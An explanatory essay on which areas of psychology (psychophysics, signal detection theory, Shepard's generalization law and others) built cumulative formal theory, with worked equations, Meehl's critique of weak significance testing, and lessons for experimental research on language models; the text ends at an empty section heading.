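# Areas of psychology that built cumulative formal theory, and what language model research can learn from them

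## What it means for a psychological theory to be formal and cumulative

Psychologists have run experiments for about 150 years and produced many findings, but relatively few theories that later researchers built on. Five areas are usually counted as exceptions: psychophysics, which relates physical stimuli to sensation; signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer perceives a signal from how readily they report one; the Rescorla-Wagner model, which treats learning as a response to surprise; drift-diffusion models, which treat a decision as evidence accumulating to a threshold; and models of working memory, the short-term store that holds a phone number while someone dials it. In these areas, researchers wrote theories as equations or programs, checked them against measurements, and revised them over decades. The question of what makes findings cumulative now also matters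 for research on language models, the programs behind chatbots, because researchers increasingly study them with experiments borrowed from psychology.

Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made the standard complaint about the rest of psychology in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978). He argued that theories in the "soft" areas (clinical, counseling, social, personality, community and school psychology) are neither accepted nor refuted. A new theory attracts enthusiasm, then mixed results, then ad hoc repairs, and finally people lose interest, "more as a function of baffled boredom than anything else." When Meehl was a student, around 1940, the journals were full of "level of aspiration", the idea that how much people demand of themselves explains a good deal about them. By the 1970s some general textbooks did not list the phrase in the index, though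 nobody had refuted the idea. Dorwin Cartwright reviewed 196 papers from the 1960s on "risky shift", the claim that groups take bigger risks than individuals, and concluded that psychologists still did not know how the risk-taking of real-life groups compares with that of individuals.

Meehl (1990) repeated the charge, while allowing for "certain striking exceptions" that he thought were easy to explain. Lakens (2025), in *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises*, found the same complaint in both of social psychology's crises of confidence. The first ran from the 1960s to the end of the 1970s, and the second started in 2010. The second crisis changed how journals and funders treat replication, but Lakens sees no comparable reform of theorizing.

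### Effects, capacities and formal models

An *effect* is a difference in behavior between conditions. In the Stroop effect, for example, people take longer to name the ink color of the word "red" printed in green than to name the color of a green patch. A *capacity* is an ability that needs explaining, such as recognizing a face or multiplying two numbers. *Theory Before the Test* (van Rooij and Baggio, 2021) argues that psychologists put too much effort into effects and neglect capacities. It illustrates the difference with two machines that multiply. One uses the schoolbook method, digit by digit, and the other adds the number to itself repeatedly. Both have the capacity to multiply. The machine that uses repeated addition also shows an effect, because it takes twice as long to compute 24 × N as 12 × N, whereas the schoolbook machine's time depends roughly on the number of digits in the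 multiplier. This effect is useful to someone who already suspects that the machines multiply and wants to know how, but the timings would be hard to interpret without that idea.

The machines are also a simple example of *model mimicry*, in which two different models predict the same data. Someone who records only the answers cannot tell the adder from the schoolbook multiplier.

A *formal model* is a theory in the form of equations or a program, so that anyone can compute its predictions. Most theories in soft psychology are verbal, and Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible hands and fine calipers*, show what that costs. Their example is an influential 1986 account of panic attacks by David Clark. A racing heart strikes a person as dangerous, the sense of danger raises arousal further, and the loop runs away into panic. Robinaugh and colleagues wrote one half of the loop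 as

A(t+1) = A(t) + α(νT(t) − A(t))

Here A is arousal, T is perceived threat, ν is the strength with which threat drives arousal, and α limits how fast arousal can change. Arousal rises at the next step if νT is larger than A and falls if it is smaller. A similar equation governs threat. Clark's theory leaves open whether each influence grows in a straight line or along an S-shaped curve, which gives four possible combinations. All four were simulated with the same calming feedback. After a jolt of arousal, the version with two straight lines settled at a moderate, steady level of arousal and threat, while another version surged and then subsided, as a panic attack does. Whether the theory predicts panic attacks therefore depends on the shapes of these influences, which it does not specify.

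That detail is the *functional form*, the shape of the curve that relates two quantities, which here is the straight line or the S-curve. The numbers α and ν are *free parameters*, which researchers have to estimate from data because the theory does not fix them. A good sign for a parameter is *selective influence*, which means that a manipulation changes only the parameter it should change. If α stands for the speed of bodily arousal, persuading a patient that a racing heart is harmless should weaken the step from arousal to perceived threat without changing α.

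Free parameters also make it easier to fit anything. Farrell and Lewandowsky's textbook chapter *Model Comparison* retells a joke that a journal really did publish in 1976, under the name Sue Do Nihm of Chang Ri Law University. Nihm's "polynomial law of sensation" holds that the perceived magnitude m of a stimulus of intensity s is

m = β₀ + β₁s + β₂s² + … + βₖsᵏ

The law fits every data set perfectly when it has as many coefficients as data points, but its curve swings wildly between the points because it has fitted the noise along with the signal. Counting parameters does not fully protect against this overfitting, since functional form also matters. The chapter describes two models of how people combine the sight and sound of speech. They have the same number of parameters, but one can produce a wider variety of results. A close fit is therefore little evidence for a theory by itself.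 In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler ask which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and whether any other outcome was likely in the first place.

### A direction or a curve

Most tests in soft psychology check predictions much less specific than a curve. A theory predicts that group A will score higher than group B, and researchers run a significance test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large in their samples if the two populations did not differ. If that probability is below a threshold, usually 5%, they count the theory as supported. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), Meehl explained why this support is so weak.

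Two groups of people almost never score exactly the same on anything. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, covering 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, religious preference, dancing and interest in woodworking. 91% of the pairs of variables showed a statistically significant relationship. Meehl also works through a pair he chose because it seems unlikely to be related, a child's speed at naming colors and the father's religion. Religion correlates with social class, social class correlates with vocabulary and the wish to please teachers, and vocabulary helps in naming colors. So there will be some difference between the religious groups, and a theory that happens to predict its direction will get credit even if it is wrong about the cause.

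Suppose, then, that someone draws theories from one urn and experiments from another and pairs them at random, so that no theory has anything to do with the experiment that tests it. Every experiment contains some true difference, and the theory guesses its direction correctly half the time. The chance that a worthless theory passes is about

½ × power

where power is the probability that the experiment detects the difference that is there. In a small, noisy study with a power of 20%, the worthless theory passes about one time in ten. In a perfect study it passes one time in two. Better experiments make the test easier. In physics the theory usually names a value, and better measurement narrows the band around that value into which the result must fall, so the test gets harder.

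The rarer true zero effects are, the more widely this argument applies. If a manipulation has no effect, a worthless theory passes only at the significance test's error rate, no matter how many people take part. Meehl conceded that his argument is less convincing for experiments that assign people to groups at random, since this breaks the links through class and vocabulary. He still expected nearly any manipulation to have some small influence, through arousal, attention or the wish to please the experimenter. That seems plausible for most manipulations psychologists try, though it is a judgment, as he presented it.

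Meehl illustrated a better test with a weather forecast. Nobody is impressed by a theory that predicts rain sometime in April, or a wetter April than May. A theory that correctly predicts which seven days it will rain deserves some attention, and one that also predicts how many inches will fall on each of them deserves much more. Similarly, in an experiment with five conditions, a blind guess at which of two conditions scores higher is right half the time, a guess at the full order of all five is right one time in 120, and a guess at all five values, each to within a tenth of the plausible range, is right about one time in 100,000. The last figure assumes that the values are independent. Neighboring points on a smooth curve are not, so a correct guess is more likely than that, and every free parameter that researchers estimate from the same data makes it more likely still. When a theory can't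 predict numbers, Meehl recommended at least predicting an ordering or the shape of a curve.

### Four tests of cumulative theory

Meehl's complaints can be reversed to give four working tests of whether a theory is cumulative. A cumulative theory predicts quantities, and its parameters carry over to new tasks. Later models keep or explain the successes of earlier ones. When the theory fails, researchers can trace the failure to a particular assumption.

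To count as predicting quantities, a theory must predict a number, or at least an ordering or a functional form, with few enough free parameters that some possible results would have refuted it. Nihm's polynomial produces any number of quantities but does not meet this standard.

Physics has the clearest examples of new theories keeping the successes of earlier ones. Physicists could derive the older gas laws from the kinetic theory of heat, so the two did not compete. Psychologists use the term "toothbrush problem", which Lakens takes from Walter Mischel, for the opposite habit of preferring to propose one's own theory rather than use somebody else's.

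Meehl invents a typical example of a parameter that does not carry over from one population to another. A theory of sociability correctly predicts a correlation of .50 between a personality measure and social class among junior high school students in Duluth. Another researcher repeats the study with Chicano high school seniors in Tucson and gets .34. Nobody can say whether the theory has failed, because it does not specify how the correlation should change between populations. Chemists, by contrast, have about a dozen independent ways of estimating Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance, and the estimates agree reasonably well. A psychological parameter carries over in this way when an estimate from one task predicts what the same people do in another.

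Locating failures is harder than it sounds. No theory T yields an observation O by itself. It needs auxiliary assumptions A, for instance that a questionnaire measures what it should, and experimental conditions C that really held. The logic runs

(T and A and C) → O

so if O does not turn up, all that follows is that T, A or C is false. Meehl imagines a study of whether social fear changes visual perception. The researcher picks introverted adolescent boys by questionnaire and has an attractive, hostile assistant make them anxious, and their perception stays as it was. Maybe fear has no influence on perception. Or the questionnaire is poor, or the assistant frightened nobody, or she forgot her part. Physicists have the same problem in a milder form, since the theory of how a cyclotron works is largely the same physics that they use the cyclotron to study.

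A formal model helps here because its assumptions are written down, so anyone can change them one at a time. Guest and Martin's *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science* illustrates this with the question of whether two 12-inch pizzas are a better deal than one 18-inch pizza. Their model computes the area of each order and picks the larger, which is the single pizza, at 254 square inches against 226. Someone who mainly likes crust can replace area with circumference and leave the rest of the model unchanged, so any disagreement between the two versions comes from that one assumption. The changed model picks the two small pizzas, which have about 75 inches of crust, compared with about 57 for the large one.

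Writing an assumption down does not make it true. Robinson, Williams and colleagues, in *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, describe how a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, such as the assumption that alertness was measured well, makes theories hard to test. Oude Maatman, in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, argues that the deeper problem is that the data are consistent with too many rival theories.

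A finding can replicate every time and still pass none of these tests. The Stroop effect is one of the most reliable findings in psychology, but it explains nothing by itself. Van Rooij and Baggio compare building a theory by collecting reliable effects to writing a novel by collecting sentences from random strings of letters. Most of the sentences found this way would be irrelevant to the novel. Replication is still necessary, because researchers can't build on results that appear in some studies but not in others.

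Popularity is also a poor guide to whether a theory is formal and cumulative, since a popular theory can disappear and a theory can stay in the textbooks for decades without predicting a single quantity. Level of aspiration was a common topic in journals before it vanished. Meehl predicted that attachment theory and dissonance theory would fade as risky shift had, but nearly fifty years later both are still in the textbooks.

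### Language models as experimental subjects

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a *prompt*, the text that a user or researcher supplies, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training on a very large amount of text produces a *base model*, which only predicts what comes next, and *post-training* turns that into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. *Temperature* controls how random the choice of token is. At zero the program always picks the most probable token, and at higher values the same prompt can lead to different answers. Many current models also produce *reasoning tokens*, text in which they work on a problem before answering.

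The linguists Rawski and Heinz quoted Meehl's sentence about baffled boredom against colleagues who study language models with methods from psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people process language. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies that the experimental work on language models is strongly cumulative. Its example is a run of studies from 2018 to 2025 on filler-gap dependencies, such as the link between "what" in "what did she eat?" and the empty place after "eat" where its meaning belongs. Later studies challenged and refined the initial results, and new methods and open datasets built on the old ones. Findings and methods did accumulate in this work, and may well have done so more than in research on risky shift. The example is weaker evidence of cumulative theory, because a field can refine its experiments for years without anyone writing down a model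 whose parameters carry over from one task to the next.

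## Psychophysics: thresholds and scales of sensation

Many people date scientific psychology from Gustav Fechner's *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), the founding text of psychophysics. Fechner started from a regularity that Ernst Weber had found in how well people tell weights and lines apart. Dzhafarov and Colonius point out in *The Fechnerian Idea* (2011) that Weber derived nothing further from it. Fechner built a mathematical theory of sensation around it, which psychologists have argued about ever since.

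### Measuring a threshold

The smallest change in a stimulus that someone can detect is the *just-noticeable difference*, or JND. There is no exact point at which detection begins. A person who compares a 100-gram weight with a 102-gram weight will sometimes pick the heavier one and sometimes not, so the experimenter has to choose a rate of detection and find the difference that produces it.

In the *method of constant stimuli*, the experimenter chooses a set of comparison weights in advance, some lighter and some heavier than the 100-gram standard, and presents each one many times in random order. The *psychometric function* plots the proportion of "heavier" answers against the comparison weight. This S-shaped curve rises from near 0% through 50%, where the two weights feel the same, to near 100%. The JND is usually the distance from the 50% point to the 75% point. Aguilar, Maertens and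 Vincent (2026), in *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise*, estimate that one reliable curve takes 100 to 150 trials.

An *adaptive staircase* saves trials by keeping them close to the threshold. A common rule makes the difference smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after any mistake. The staircase settles around the difference where a step down and a step up are equally likely. If p is the probability of a correct answer, this happens when p² = ½, so the observer is right about 71% of the time. The staircase gives little information about the rest of the curve.

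The size of a JND therefore depends partly on convention. Fechner assumed that the psychometric function follows a cumulative normal curve. On such a curve, using the 60% point instead of the 75% point gives a JND a little over a third as large.

### From Weber's law to Fechner's scale

Weber's law holds that the JND is a constant fraction of the stimulus:

ΔI / I = k

In Weber's law, ΔI = kI, I is the intensity of the stimulus, ΔI is the just-noticeable difference (JND), and k is the Weber fraction. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) gives the example of lifted weights, with k = 0.02. Someone holding 100 g needs 2 g more to notice a difference, and someone holding 1,000 g needs 20 g more. Aguilar and colleagues list fractions of about 8% to 10% for brightness and 4% for line length. Because k is the law's only free parameter, an estimate from light weights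 predicts the threshold for heavy ones, and measurements could easily show that prediction to be wrong.

One explanation of Weber's law is that weak stimuli are more common in nature than strong ones, with frequency roughly proportional to 1/I, where I is intensity. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) describes how the most informative code for such stimuli is logarithmic, which produces Weber's law. The paper looks for the same pattern inside language models.

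Fechner wanted a scale of sensation, and the textbook route to it counts JNDs. Starting from an intensity I₀, one JND leads to I₀(1 + k), a second leads to I₀(1 + k)², and after n of them

I = I₀(1 + k)ⁿ

Taking logarithms gives the number of JNDs between the two intensities:

n = ln(I / I₀) / ln(1 + k)

With k = 0.02, doubling a weight from 100 g to 200 g takes ln 2 / ln 1.02 ≈ 35 steps. Doubling it from 1,000 g to 2,000 g also takes about 35, although it adds ten times as many grams.

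Up to this point the argument concerns only what people can tell apart. The next step adds the assumption that **all JNDs are subjectively equal**, so that each one adds the same amount c to the sensation S:

S = cn = [c / ln(1 + k)] × ln(I / I₀)

Under Fechner's logarithmic law, multiplying the stimulus by a fixed factor always adds a fixed amount of sensation. To derive it, Fechner assumed that all just noticeable differences feel equally large. Weber's data could not establish this, because a person who can only just tell 100 g from 102 g, and 1,000 g from 1,020 g, may not feel the two steps as equal.

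Critics also attacked the mathematics. A common version of the derivation treats the JND as infinitely small and integrates, which gives S = (c/k) ln(I/I₀). In 1886 the physicist Elsas pointed out that this contradicts the premise that each JND adds c to sensation, because under the formula one JND adds (c/k) ln(1 + k). The two amounts differ by about 1% when k is 0.02 and about 9% when k is 0.2. Fechner replied that the calculation requires a small k. Dzhafarov and Colonius defend him on this point, because an experimenter can make k as small as they like by choosing a detection rate close to 50%.

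They also recovered a forgotten derivation from the *Elements* that does without JNDs. Suppose that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio, and that felt differences add up. Then for any three stimuli a, b and c in increasing order,

F(b/a) + F(c/b) = F(c/a)

and the only well-behaved function F that satisfies this is a logarithm. Fechner called the assumption about ratios "Weber's law" as well, which confused readers for more than a century. The derivation is valid, but it still has to assume that equal ratios feel equally different.

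### Thurstone's comparisons and Stevens's numbers

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to build a scale for things with no physical measure at all, such as the seriousness of crimes. He assumed that each item makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution. The probability that someone ranks item 1 above item 2 is then

P = Φ( (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

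Here m is the average impression an item makes, s is the spread of those impressions, and Φ turns a distance in standard units into a probability. In the simplest version, all the spreads are equal. If people rank crime A above crime B 84% of the time, A and B are one unit apart, and if they rank B above C 69% of the time, B and C are half a unit apart. A and C must then be 1.5 units apart, so people should rank A above C about 93% of the time. This third percentage tests the model because the first two leave nothing to adjust.

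Thurstone's scale, like Fechner's, comes from how often people confuse things. S. S. Stevens thought this was the wrong kind of evidence, and in the 1950s he asked people for numbers. In *magnitude estimation*, an observer sees a series of lights and gives each one a number in proportion to how bright it looks. Stevens (1957) found that the answers follow a power law:

S = aIᵇ

The constant a depends on the numbers the observer uses, and the exponent b depends on the sense. In *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024) cite an exponent of 0.33 for the brightness of a small target and 3.5 for electric shocks to the fingertips. Doubling the light multiplies the target's apparent brightness by 2^0.33, or about 1.26, so the target needs roughly eight times as much light to look twice as bright. Doubling the current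 makes a shock feel about eleven times as strong. For the length of a line the exponent is close to 1, so a line twice as long looks about twice as long.

Under Fechner's law, doubling a stimulus's intensity adds a fixed amount to the sensation, while under Stevens's it multiplies the sensation by a fixed factor. Stevens presented his results as a refutation of Fechner, and they did show that people's ratings do not grow logarithmically with intensity. It is less clear that they refute a law about sensation, because the two laws summarize different data. Fechner's scale is based on right and wrong answers about tiny differences and assumes that all JNDs are equal steps in sensation, whereas Stevens's is based on numbers that people assign to clearly visible stimuli and assumes that those numbers faithfully reflect the sensation. If ratings grow as the square root of intensity, the sensation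 may do the same, or it may grow in proportion to intensity and people may compress it when they turn it into numbers. Aguilar and colleagues show that such pairs of explanations predict identical ratings, a case of model mimicry.

People do seem to have trouble rating sensations with numbers. In *On the difficulty to think in ratios*, Mertens, Mertens and Lerche (2021) reversed the usual scale for 20 participants, so that smaller numbers meant brighter lights, and this changed how extreme the ratings were. However, Stevens compared just noticeable differences (JNDs) with judgments of "half as strong" and "twice as strong" and concluded that JNDs are not subjectively equal. *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* adds that summing the JNDs of two different sounds failed to predict how their loudness grows.

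### Where Weber's law fails

Fechner already knew that Weber's law breaks down outside a middle range of intensities. *Investigating the Perception of Translational Shape-Changing Haptic Interfaces* (2025) gives a recent example from touch. Ten people held a device and judged how far part of it had moved. The Weber fraction more than doubled, from 0.293 for movements of 6 mm to 0.625 for movements of 0.48 mm.

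Pure tones deviate from Weber's law more subtly. Under the law, multiplying a tone's intensity by λ also multiplies the intensity of the just noticeably louder tone by λ. For pure tones, the second factor is closer to λᵠ, with φ close to but not equal to 1, which psychologists call the "near-miss" to Weber's law. Even a small difference adds up over the range of hearing. Suppose that φ is 0.99 and that a quiet tone must become 30% more intense for a listener to notice the change. A tone a million times more intense then needs an increase of only about 13%. Gselmann, Doble and Hsu (2025), in *On Iverson's law of similarity*, note that the near-miss formula also fails at low intensities, and that departures from Weber's law are common across the senses.

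A standard repair adds a constant d:

ΔI = k(I + d)

The constant d matters when I is small and hardly at all when I is large. Zhou and colleagues use a more general version that also raises I + d to a power. In the touch study, the simpler formula reproduces both thresholds exactly with k = 0.26 and d = 0.66 mm. But like Nihm's polynomial, it has as many free parameters as data points, so testing it requires thresholds at several more intensities.

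How much of Fechner's theory goes down with Weber's law? Less than one might expect, on Dzhafarov and Colonius's reading. They take his central idea to be that the felt difference between two stimuli is the sum of an observer's sensitivity at every point between them:

S(b) − S(a) = ∫ H(x) dx, from a to b

The experimenter can read H(x), the sensitivity at intensity x, from the slope of the psychometric function. If H(x) is proportional to 1/x, Weber's law holds and the scale is logarithmic. If H(x) falls more slowly, as 1/x^α with α between 0 and 1, the scale is a power function much like Stevens's. A failure of Weber's law therefore changes only the sensitivity function, not the rule for adding up sensitivities. Meehl found this kind of traceable failure missing in soft psychology. Using the rule still requires assuming that sensitivity measures how fast sensation grows.

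### The charge of circularity

Fechner measured sensation by counting JNDs, but checking that JNDs measure sensation would seem to require another measure of sensation, which he did not have. *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* (Luchetti, 2024) describes this as a general problem of measurement. The first people to read temperature from the length of a mercury column had to know how mercury expands with temperature, which is hard to find out without a thermometer.

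Some critics have raised a more radical objection, that sensation is not a quantity at all. William James argued that the feeling of scarlet does not contain the feeling of pink as a part, the way 5 g contains 2 g. Johannes von Kries had made a similar argument, and more recently Joel Michell has argued that psychologists in general assume the attributes they study are quantities without testing whether they are.

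Luchetti answers the first objection with the history of thermometry. Scientists used thermometers and the theory of heat to correct each other over many rounds, without starting from a perfect standard. He counts Fechner's scale as a successful first step in a similar process, even though later work showed that JNDs are a poor universal unit. Fechner's standard was the human body, and he was the only subject in his weight experiments, so his scale also relied on the assumption that other people's senses work much like his own.

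The analogy with heat helps only if independent methods eventually agree, and in psychophysics the record is mixed. Summed JNDs did badly for loudness but do well for scatterplots, where people judge how strongly two variables correlate from a cloud of dots. *The nature of correlation perception in scatterplots* estimated the same parameter of the perceptual curve from discrimination and from magnitude estimates, and got 0.94 both times. Because the two tasks are so different, the parameter is unlikely to be an artifact of either.

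Part of the second objection can be tested experimentally. If the step from gray A to gray B looks larger than the step from D to E, and the step from B to C looks larger than the step from E to F, then the step from A to C should look larger than the step from D to F. If observers regularly violated this rule, no assignment of numbers could represent how different the grays look. If they obey it and a few similar rules, numbers can represent the differences, whether or not scarlet contains pink. This seems enough for a scientific scale, though it probably would not have satisfied James.

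The reply does not extend easily to the rest of psychology. Sensations have physical stimuli that anyone can measure, but Uher, Arnulf and Hanfstingl (2025), in *Critical debates on quantitative psychology and measurement*, stress that many other mental phenomena have no such observable counterpart.

### Joining discrimination and ratings

Zhou and colleagues argue that Weber's law and Stevens's law can both be true of the same observer. In their model a stimulus of intensity s produces an internal response with an average μ(s) and random variation of size σ(s). Ratings reveal the average. Discrimination depends on how fast the average changes compared with the noise:

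sensitivity = |μ′(s)| / σ(s)

This is a small-step version of d′, the measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory. Weber's law requires sensitivity to be proportional to 1/s, and many combinations of average and noise satisfy it. Fechner chose a logarithmic average with constant noise. An average that grows in proportion to the stimulus also works if the noise grows in proportion to it too. We can't distinguish these combinations using discrimination data alone.

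Adding the ratings narrows the choice. Suppose that ratings follow a power law, so that μ = sᵇ, and that the noise is a fixed fraction g of the average. Then

sensitivity = b·sᵇ⁻¹ / (g·sᵇ) = (b/g) × (1/s)

which is Weber's law, with a Weber fraction of g/b, for any positive exponent. Brightness with b = 0.33 and a Weber fraction of 10% needs noise of about 3% of the average response.

Zhou and colleagues tried to predict ratings from discrimination data for five attributes in vision, hearing and taste, using a noise model from recordings of neurons and the generalized form of Weber's law. The predictions fit well, but each had three free parameters, and Aguilar and colleagues point out that the noise parameter ranged from 0.001 to 58 across the data sets. A stricter test would estimate the noise separately and then predict the shape of the ratings with no free parameters.

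Aguilar and colleagues also reject the premise that ratings reveal the average response, for the reasons that made Stevens's numbers doubtful. They prefer *difference scaling*, in which an observer sees three stimuli and reports which neighboring pair differs more. Zhou and colleagues had argued that such judgments reflect only summed sensitivity. Aguilar and colleagues tested this by simulating observers with different internal curves but identical discrimination, using 1,200 trials per simulation. Difference scaling recovered the right curve in most cases. It was inaccurate for steeply accelerating curves with strong noise that grows with the response, where the average error reached 16% of the scale. The simulations answer the objection in principle, but the simulated observers followed the method's decision rule almost exactly, and a real observer might instead pick whichever pair contains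 the brightest light.

### Shepard's law of generalization

Roger Shepard's law of generalization, published in 1987, concerns how people and animals extend what they have learned about one stimulus to others. *If Mathematical Psychology Did Not Exist We Might Need to Invent It* presents the law and its later extensions as a counterexample to the view that psychology has no cumulative theory. Shepard first used the rank order of how often people confuse stimuli, or how similar they find them, to place the stimuli as points in a "psychological space". The probability of generalizing from one point to another then falls exponentially with the distance d between them:

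g(d) = e^(−d/m)

where m sets how quickly generalization fades. The method uses only the rank order of the data, so it does not build the exponential shape in.

Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, outline why the curve should have this shape. Imagine someone who gets sick from a mushroom of a certain shade of brown. The poisonous kind covers some interval of shades, but its length s and its position are unknown. If the person knows nothing about lengths beyond an average, the least committal assumption is that the probability of a length s is proportional to e^(−s/m). An interval of length s can cover the first mushroom in a range of positions of total length s. In a range of length s − d it also covers a second mushroom at distance d, provided that s is larger than d. The probability that the second mushroom is poisonous is therefore

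∫ (s − d) e^(−s/m) ds, from d to ∞, divided by ∫ s e^(−s/m) ds, from 0 to ∞

and this works out to exactly e^(−d/m). If m is 10 shades, a mushroom 10 shades away has a 37% chance of being poisonous, and one 20 shades away has a 14% chance. Other reasonable assumptions about lengths give nearly the same curve.

Others have reached the exponential from different premises. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* defines distance by the information it takes to turn one item into another, so that the law could also cover pictures and text that do not fit into a simple space. Frank (2018) argues in *The Price equation program* that the exponential follows only from the fact that shifting a sensible perceptual scale by a constant should make no difference, and that the rest of the other derivations is superfluous. If so, an exponential curve does little to support Shepard's account of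 *why* generalization falls off, and support has to come from predictions that the other derivations do not share.

The curve itself has held up fairly well. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* found it in bees that had learned a feeding place relative to a landmark, and *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) extends it to more realistic materials. But Nosofsky (1988) found that a Gaussian curve, e^(−d²), described his identification and categorization data. The two curves differ most clearly near the original stimulus, where the exponential drops immediately and the Gaussian is nearly flat.

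Bayesian models extended Shepard's law from one example to several. Shepard's derivation treats a mushroom as something that happens to fall inside the poisonous region. The newer models assume that examples are drawn at random from the region, which favors smaller regions. Suppose that two regions, 10 and 20 shades wide, both contain all the examples and were equally probable to begin with. Each example is twice as probable under the narrow region, so the odds in its favor are 2 to 1 after one example and 16 to 1 after four. As the models predict, people generalize less widely when they see more examples within the same range.

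*Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) treats this preference for small regions as a candidate second law of generalization, but acknowledges that Shepard's model will need a different extension if the preference does not hold broadly. *Exhuming similarity* objects to the broader goal of deriving similarity itself from Bayesian generalization, on the grounds that people often have to compare two things before they have any hypotheses about what the things share.

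## Signal detection theory: separating sensitivity from willingness to respond

Suppose an experimenter plays a listener 100 very faint tones, one at a time, and she answers "yes, there was a tone" 90 times. She may have excellent hearing, or she may say yes whenever she is in doubt. When an experiment presents one thing at a time, a yes depends both on what the observer perceives and on how ready she is to say yes. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of a memory test consisting of 25 faces that people studied earlier. Someone with complete amnesia who says "I saw this one" every time scores 100%. Fechner largely avoided this problem by having people compare two weights and pick one.

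The face test also needs new faces, and the hearing test needs trials without a tone. The *hit rate*, H, is the proportion of yes answers when the signal is present, and the *false-alarm rate*, FA, is the proportion of yes answers when it is absent. Signal detection theory turns these two rates into one number for how well the observer perceives the signal and another for how willing she is to say yes.

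### From radar to the laboratory

Radar operators in the Second World War had the same problem. An operator who reports every blip will miss no aircraft but raise many false alarms. In the early 1950s, engineers at MIT and the University of Michigan worked out a general theory of detecting signals in noise, and the psychologists Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied it to people. In *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (1954), they treated an observer looking for a flash on a uniform background as making a decision from uncertain evidence. In two experiments in *The human use of information* (1954), they found that observers tend toward the behavior that maximizes their expected gain. David Green and Swets brought the work together in a 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Swets later helped bring the method into medical diagnosis, according to *John Swets*, a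 short profile from the Association for Psychological Science.

Psychologists already knew half of signal detection theory from Thurstone, who assumed that impressions of a stimulus vary according to a normal distribution. The theory added a rule for answering when there is only one item to judge.

### Computing d′ and c

In signal detection theory, each trial produces some amount of internal evidence. The amounts are normally distributed with the same spread whether or not there is a signal, but their average is higher when there is one. The two distributions overlap, so silence sometimes produces more evidence than a tone. The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a *criterion* she has chosen.

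*Sensitivity*, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Researchers compute it with the function z, which inverts the Φ in Thurstone's formula and so turns a proportion back into a distance in standard deviations. Half of a normal distribution lies below its average, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the average, so z(0.84) ≈ 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) ≈ −1.

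Put the average of the no-signal distribution at 0 and the criterion at k. The false-alarm rate is the part of that distribution above k, which means that z(FA) = −k. The signal distribution has its average at d′, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

The usual measure of the criterion, c, is its distance from the point halfway between the two averages, k − d′/2, which works out to

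c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

An observer with c = 0 favors neither yes nor no. A negative c means she says yes on little evidence, and a positive c means she needs a lot of evidence before she says yes.

Suppose one observer has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, so d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 and c is 0. A second has a hit rate of 0.93 and a false-alarm rate of 0.31. Her z-values are about 1.48 and −0.50, which gives a d′ of about 2 and a c of about −0.5. If half the trials contain a signal, the first observer is right 84% of the time and the second 81%. In a more extreme case from Wixted, an observer with a hit rate of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50 is right only 74% of the time but still has a d′ of 2. Ranking these three people by percent correct would suggest that they differ in ability, although on this theory they differ only in how readily they say yes.

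The formulas fail when someone makes no errors of one kind, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Researchers then usually assume that more trials would have produced an error and count half of one, so 25 hits out of 25 becomes 24.5 out of 25.

### The ROC curve and the case against a fixed threshold

A *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves. For an observer with a d′ of 2, the curve runs through the three pairs of rates above. For an observer who can't tell signal from noise, it is the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

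Researchers can trace the curve by paying or instructing people to be more or less cautious. A quicker method is to ask people how confident they are, for instance on a six-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Counting only "definitely yes" as a yes gives the strictest point on the curve. Counting "probably yes" as well gives a more lenient point, and continuing down the scale this way gives five points in all.

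The ROC curve also connects the yes/no task to Fechner's kind of experiment. Suppose the observer with a d′ of 2 hears two intervals and has to say which one contained the tone. Thurstone's formula predicts, with no free parameters left, that she will be right with probability Φ(2/√2), or about 92%. This probability also equals the area under her ROC curve. The area equals the percentage correct in such a forced choice even if the distributions are not normal.

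The shape of the curve is evidence about whether perception has a fixed threshold. On the simplest threshold theory, a tone crosses the threshold with probability p and silence never does. When nothing crosses, the observer guesses yes with probability g. That gives FA = g and

H = p + (1 − p) × FA

which is a straight line. An observer with rates of 0.84 and 0.16 would have p ≈ 0.81. If she then became so cautious that her false-alarm rate fell to 0.02, the threshold theory predicts that her hit rate would hardly change, at 0.81. Signal detection theory predicts a hit rate of about 0.48. Measured ROC curves in perception and memory are usually bowed, which counts heavily against this version of the threshold.

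A bowed curve from confidence ratings does not rule out every theory in which the observer is in one of a few distinct states. If people in the same state spread their answers over several confidence levels, their ratings can produce a bowed curve without any graded evidence, another case of model mimicry. Defenders of such theories therefore put more weight on curves from plain yes/no answers under different payoffs or base rates. But people tend to shift their criterion too little in these experiments, so the points lie close together and a line and a gentle curve fit them about equally well.

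### Moving one parameter at a time

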